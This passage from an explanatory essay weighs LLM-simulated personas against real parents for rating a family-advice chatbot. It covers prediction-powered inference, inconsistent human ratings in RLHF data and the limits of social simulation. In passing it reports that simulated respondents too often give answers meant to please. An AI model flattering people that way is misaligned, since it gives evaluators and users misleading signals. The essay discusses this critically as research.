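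*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on many more people. Statistical models trained on survey answers made the samples as informative as samples 7 to 12 percent larger, and language models helped less. Hullman and colleagues report a study of moral dilemmas, which is closer to a value evaluation. Adding 100,000 decisions by a language model to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions.

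*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) works out how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the margin of error becomes misleadingly small. If a model's answers to a question are only as informative as those of 40 people, running it 10,000 times would produce a very precise figure that could easily be wrong.

Prediction-powered inference also requires assumptions that the developer has to defend. The replies that parents rate and those that only personas rate must come from the same population, which random selection ensures. When the personas represent additional parents, those parents and the ones who give ratings must also come from the same population, because a correction learned from evangelical parents may be wrong for Muslim parents. The language model must not have trained on the human ratings used for the correction, and there must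 be enough of those ratings to estimate the correction reliably. The method also can't repair a biased human sample, so if only easygoing parents volunteer, the corrected estimate will describe easygoing parents rather than parents in general.

Hullman and colleagues also caution that by the time researchers have enough human answers to correct the model reliably, those answers may be all they need. The personas could still be worth using to estimate an average over a chatbot's many replies, but the developer would do better to recruit another 50 parents when judging a single reply.

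### When people's own judgments are unstable

A defender of personas could object that parents are also a poor standard, because their verdicts may change from week to week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of inconsistent ratings. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings.) In the original PRISM data, one person rated the same exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The exchange was just "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help. In another dataset, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to the same request worded differently.

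These are extreme cases, but milder inconsistency was common. When people in PRISM rated two nearly identical exchanges, their ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs. In the harm dataset, ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers have different causes. Some people have no opinion but answer because someone asked. Others form an opinion on the spot, depending on what the wording brings to mind, and a few misread the task. The researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone had given identical content clearly different ratings, and attributed 57 percent of them to having no real opinion. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't mean that most ratings had no opinion behind them.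 In nearly a third of the cases, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model ratings of 87 and 54. A mother could similarly see the chatbot's list of reasons for and against the lessons as balanced one day and evasive the next.

A persona's ratings aren't more valid just because they are steadier than a parent's. If a mother has no settled view, a persona that consistently gives a 4 misrepresents her. Random changes in parents' ratings also tend to cancel out when the developer averages over enough parents.

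A wording that pushes everyone in the same direction is more dangerous than random error, because averaging doesn't remove the bias. The developer can test for this by asking half the parents the same question in different words. Parents should also be able to answer "no opinion", and the results should report how many did. Parents who answer consistently may still interpret the question differently. For example, one may take "acceptable" to mean accurate, while another takes it to mean respectful. A few interviews would reveal such differences.

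Removing inconsistent parents is risky. In the harm dataset, leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. People who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of this link. The filter would then favour people with strict views, whether or not those views are genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering leads to better models. A developer could report results with and without the inconsistent parents.

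### Limited use while the evidence accumulates

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations can already be used for pilot studies, which look for problems in a design before people take part, and for exploratory studies, in which missing an interesting possibility can be worse than raising a false alarm. They also think researchers have tried only a small fraction of the methods that could make simulations more accurate.

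The strongest evidence Anthis and colleagues cite is a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4's predictions of the effect sizes had a 91 percent correlation with the actual results, after adjusting for measurement error, compared with 84 percent for lay forecasters. The model was predicting how people in general would respond, which is easier than answering as a particular person. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend asking a model to predict as an expert would instead of telling it "You are a...". Amin and colleagues later got fairly good results by asking models for percentages in this way.

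Anthis and colleagues list five problems that researchers still have to solve. Simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups and too often give answers meant to please. They can also give humanlike answers for reasons unrelated to how people think, and may fail on new kinds of questions. Anthis and colleagues expect better models to help with much of this, but later evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer personas improved some measures without reliably reducing the number of people a study needs.

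Too many false alarms can also be a problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. A developer who used personas to compare twenty pairs of drafts might see a clear winner in nearly all of them, even if parents had a preference in only a few. This does little harm if the developer then asks parents about the apparent winners, but a developer who chose drafts from the persona results alone would often be acting on a difference that doesn't exist.

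Anthis and colleagues also encourage researchers to publish a simulation's predictions before collecting the human data, ideally next to forecasts by human experts. The developer of the family-advice chatbot could do this with little extra work. Before each round with parents, the developer would record which ten of the next hundred replies the personas rated lowest, and ask a few youth pastors and imams to pick the ten they expect parents to dislike most. After several rounds, the developer would know how many of the replies that parents disliked were on each list.
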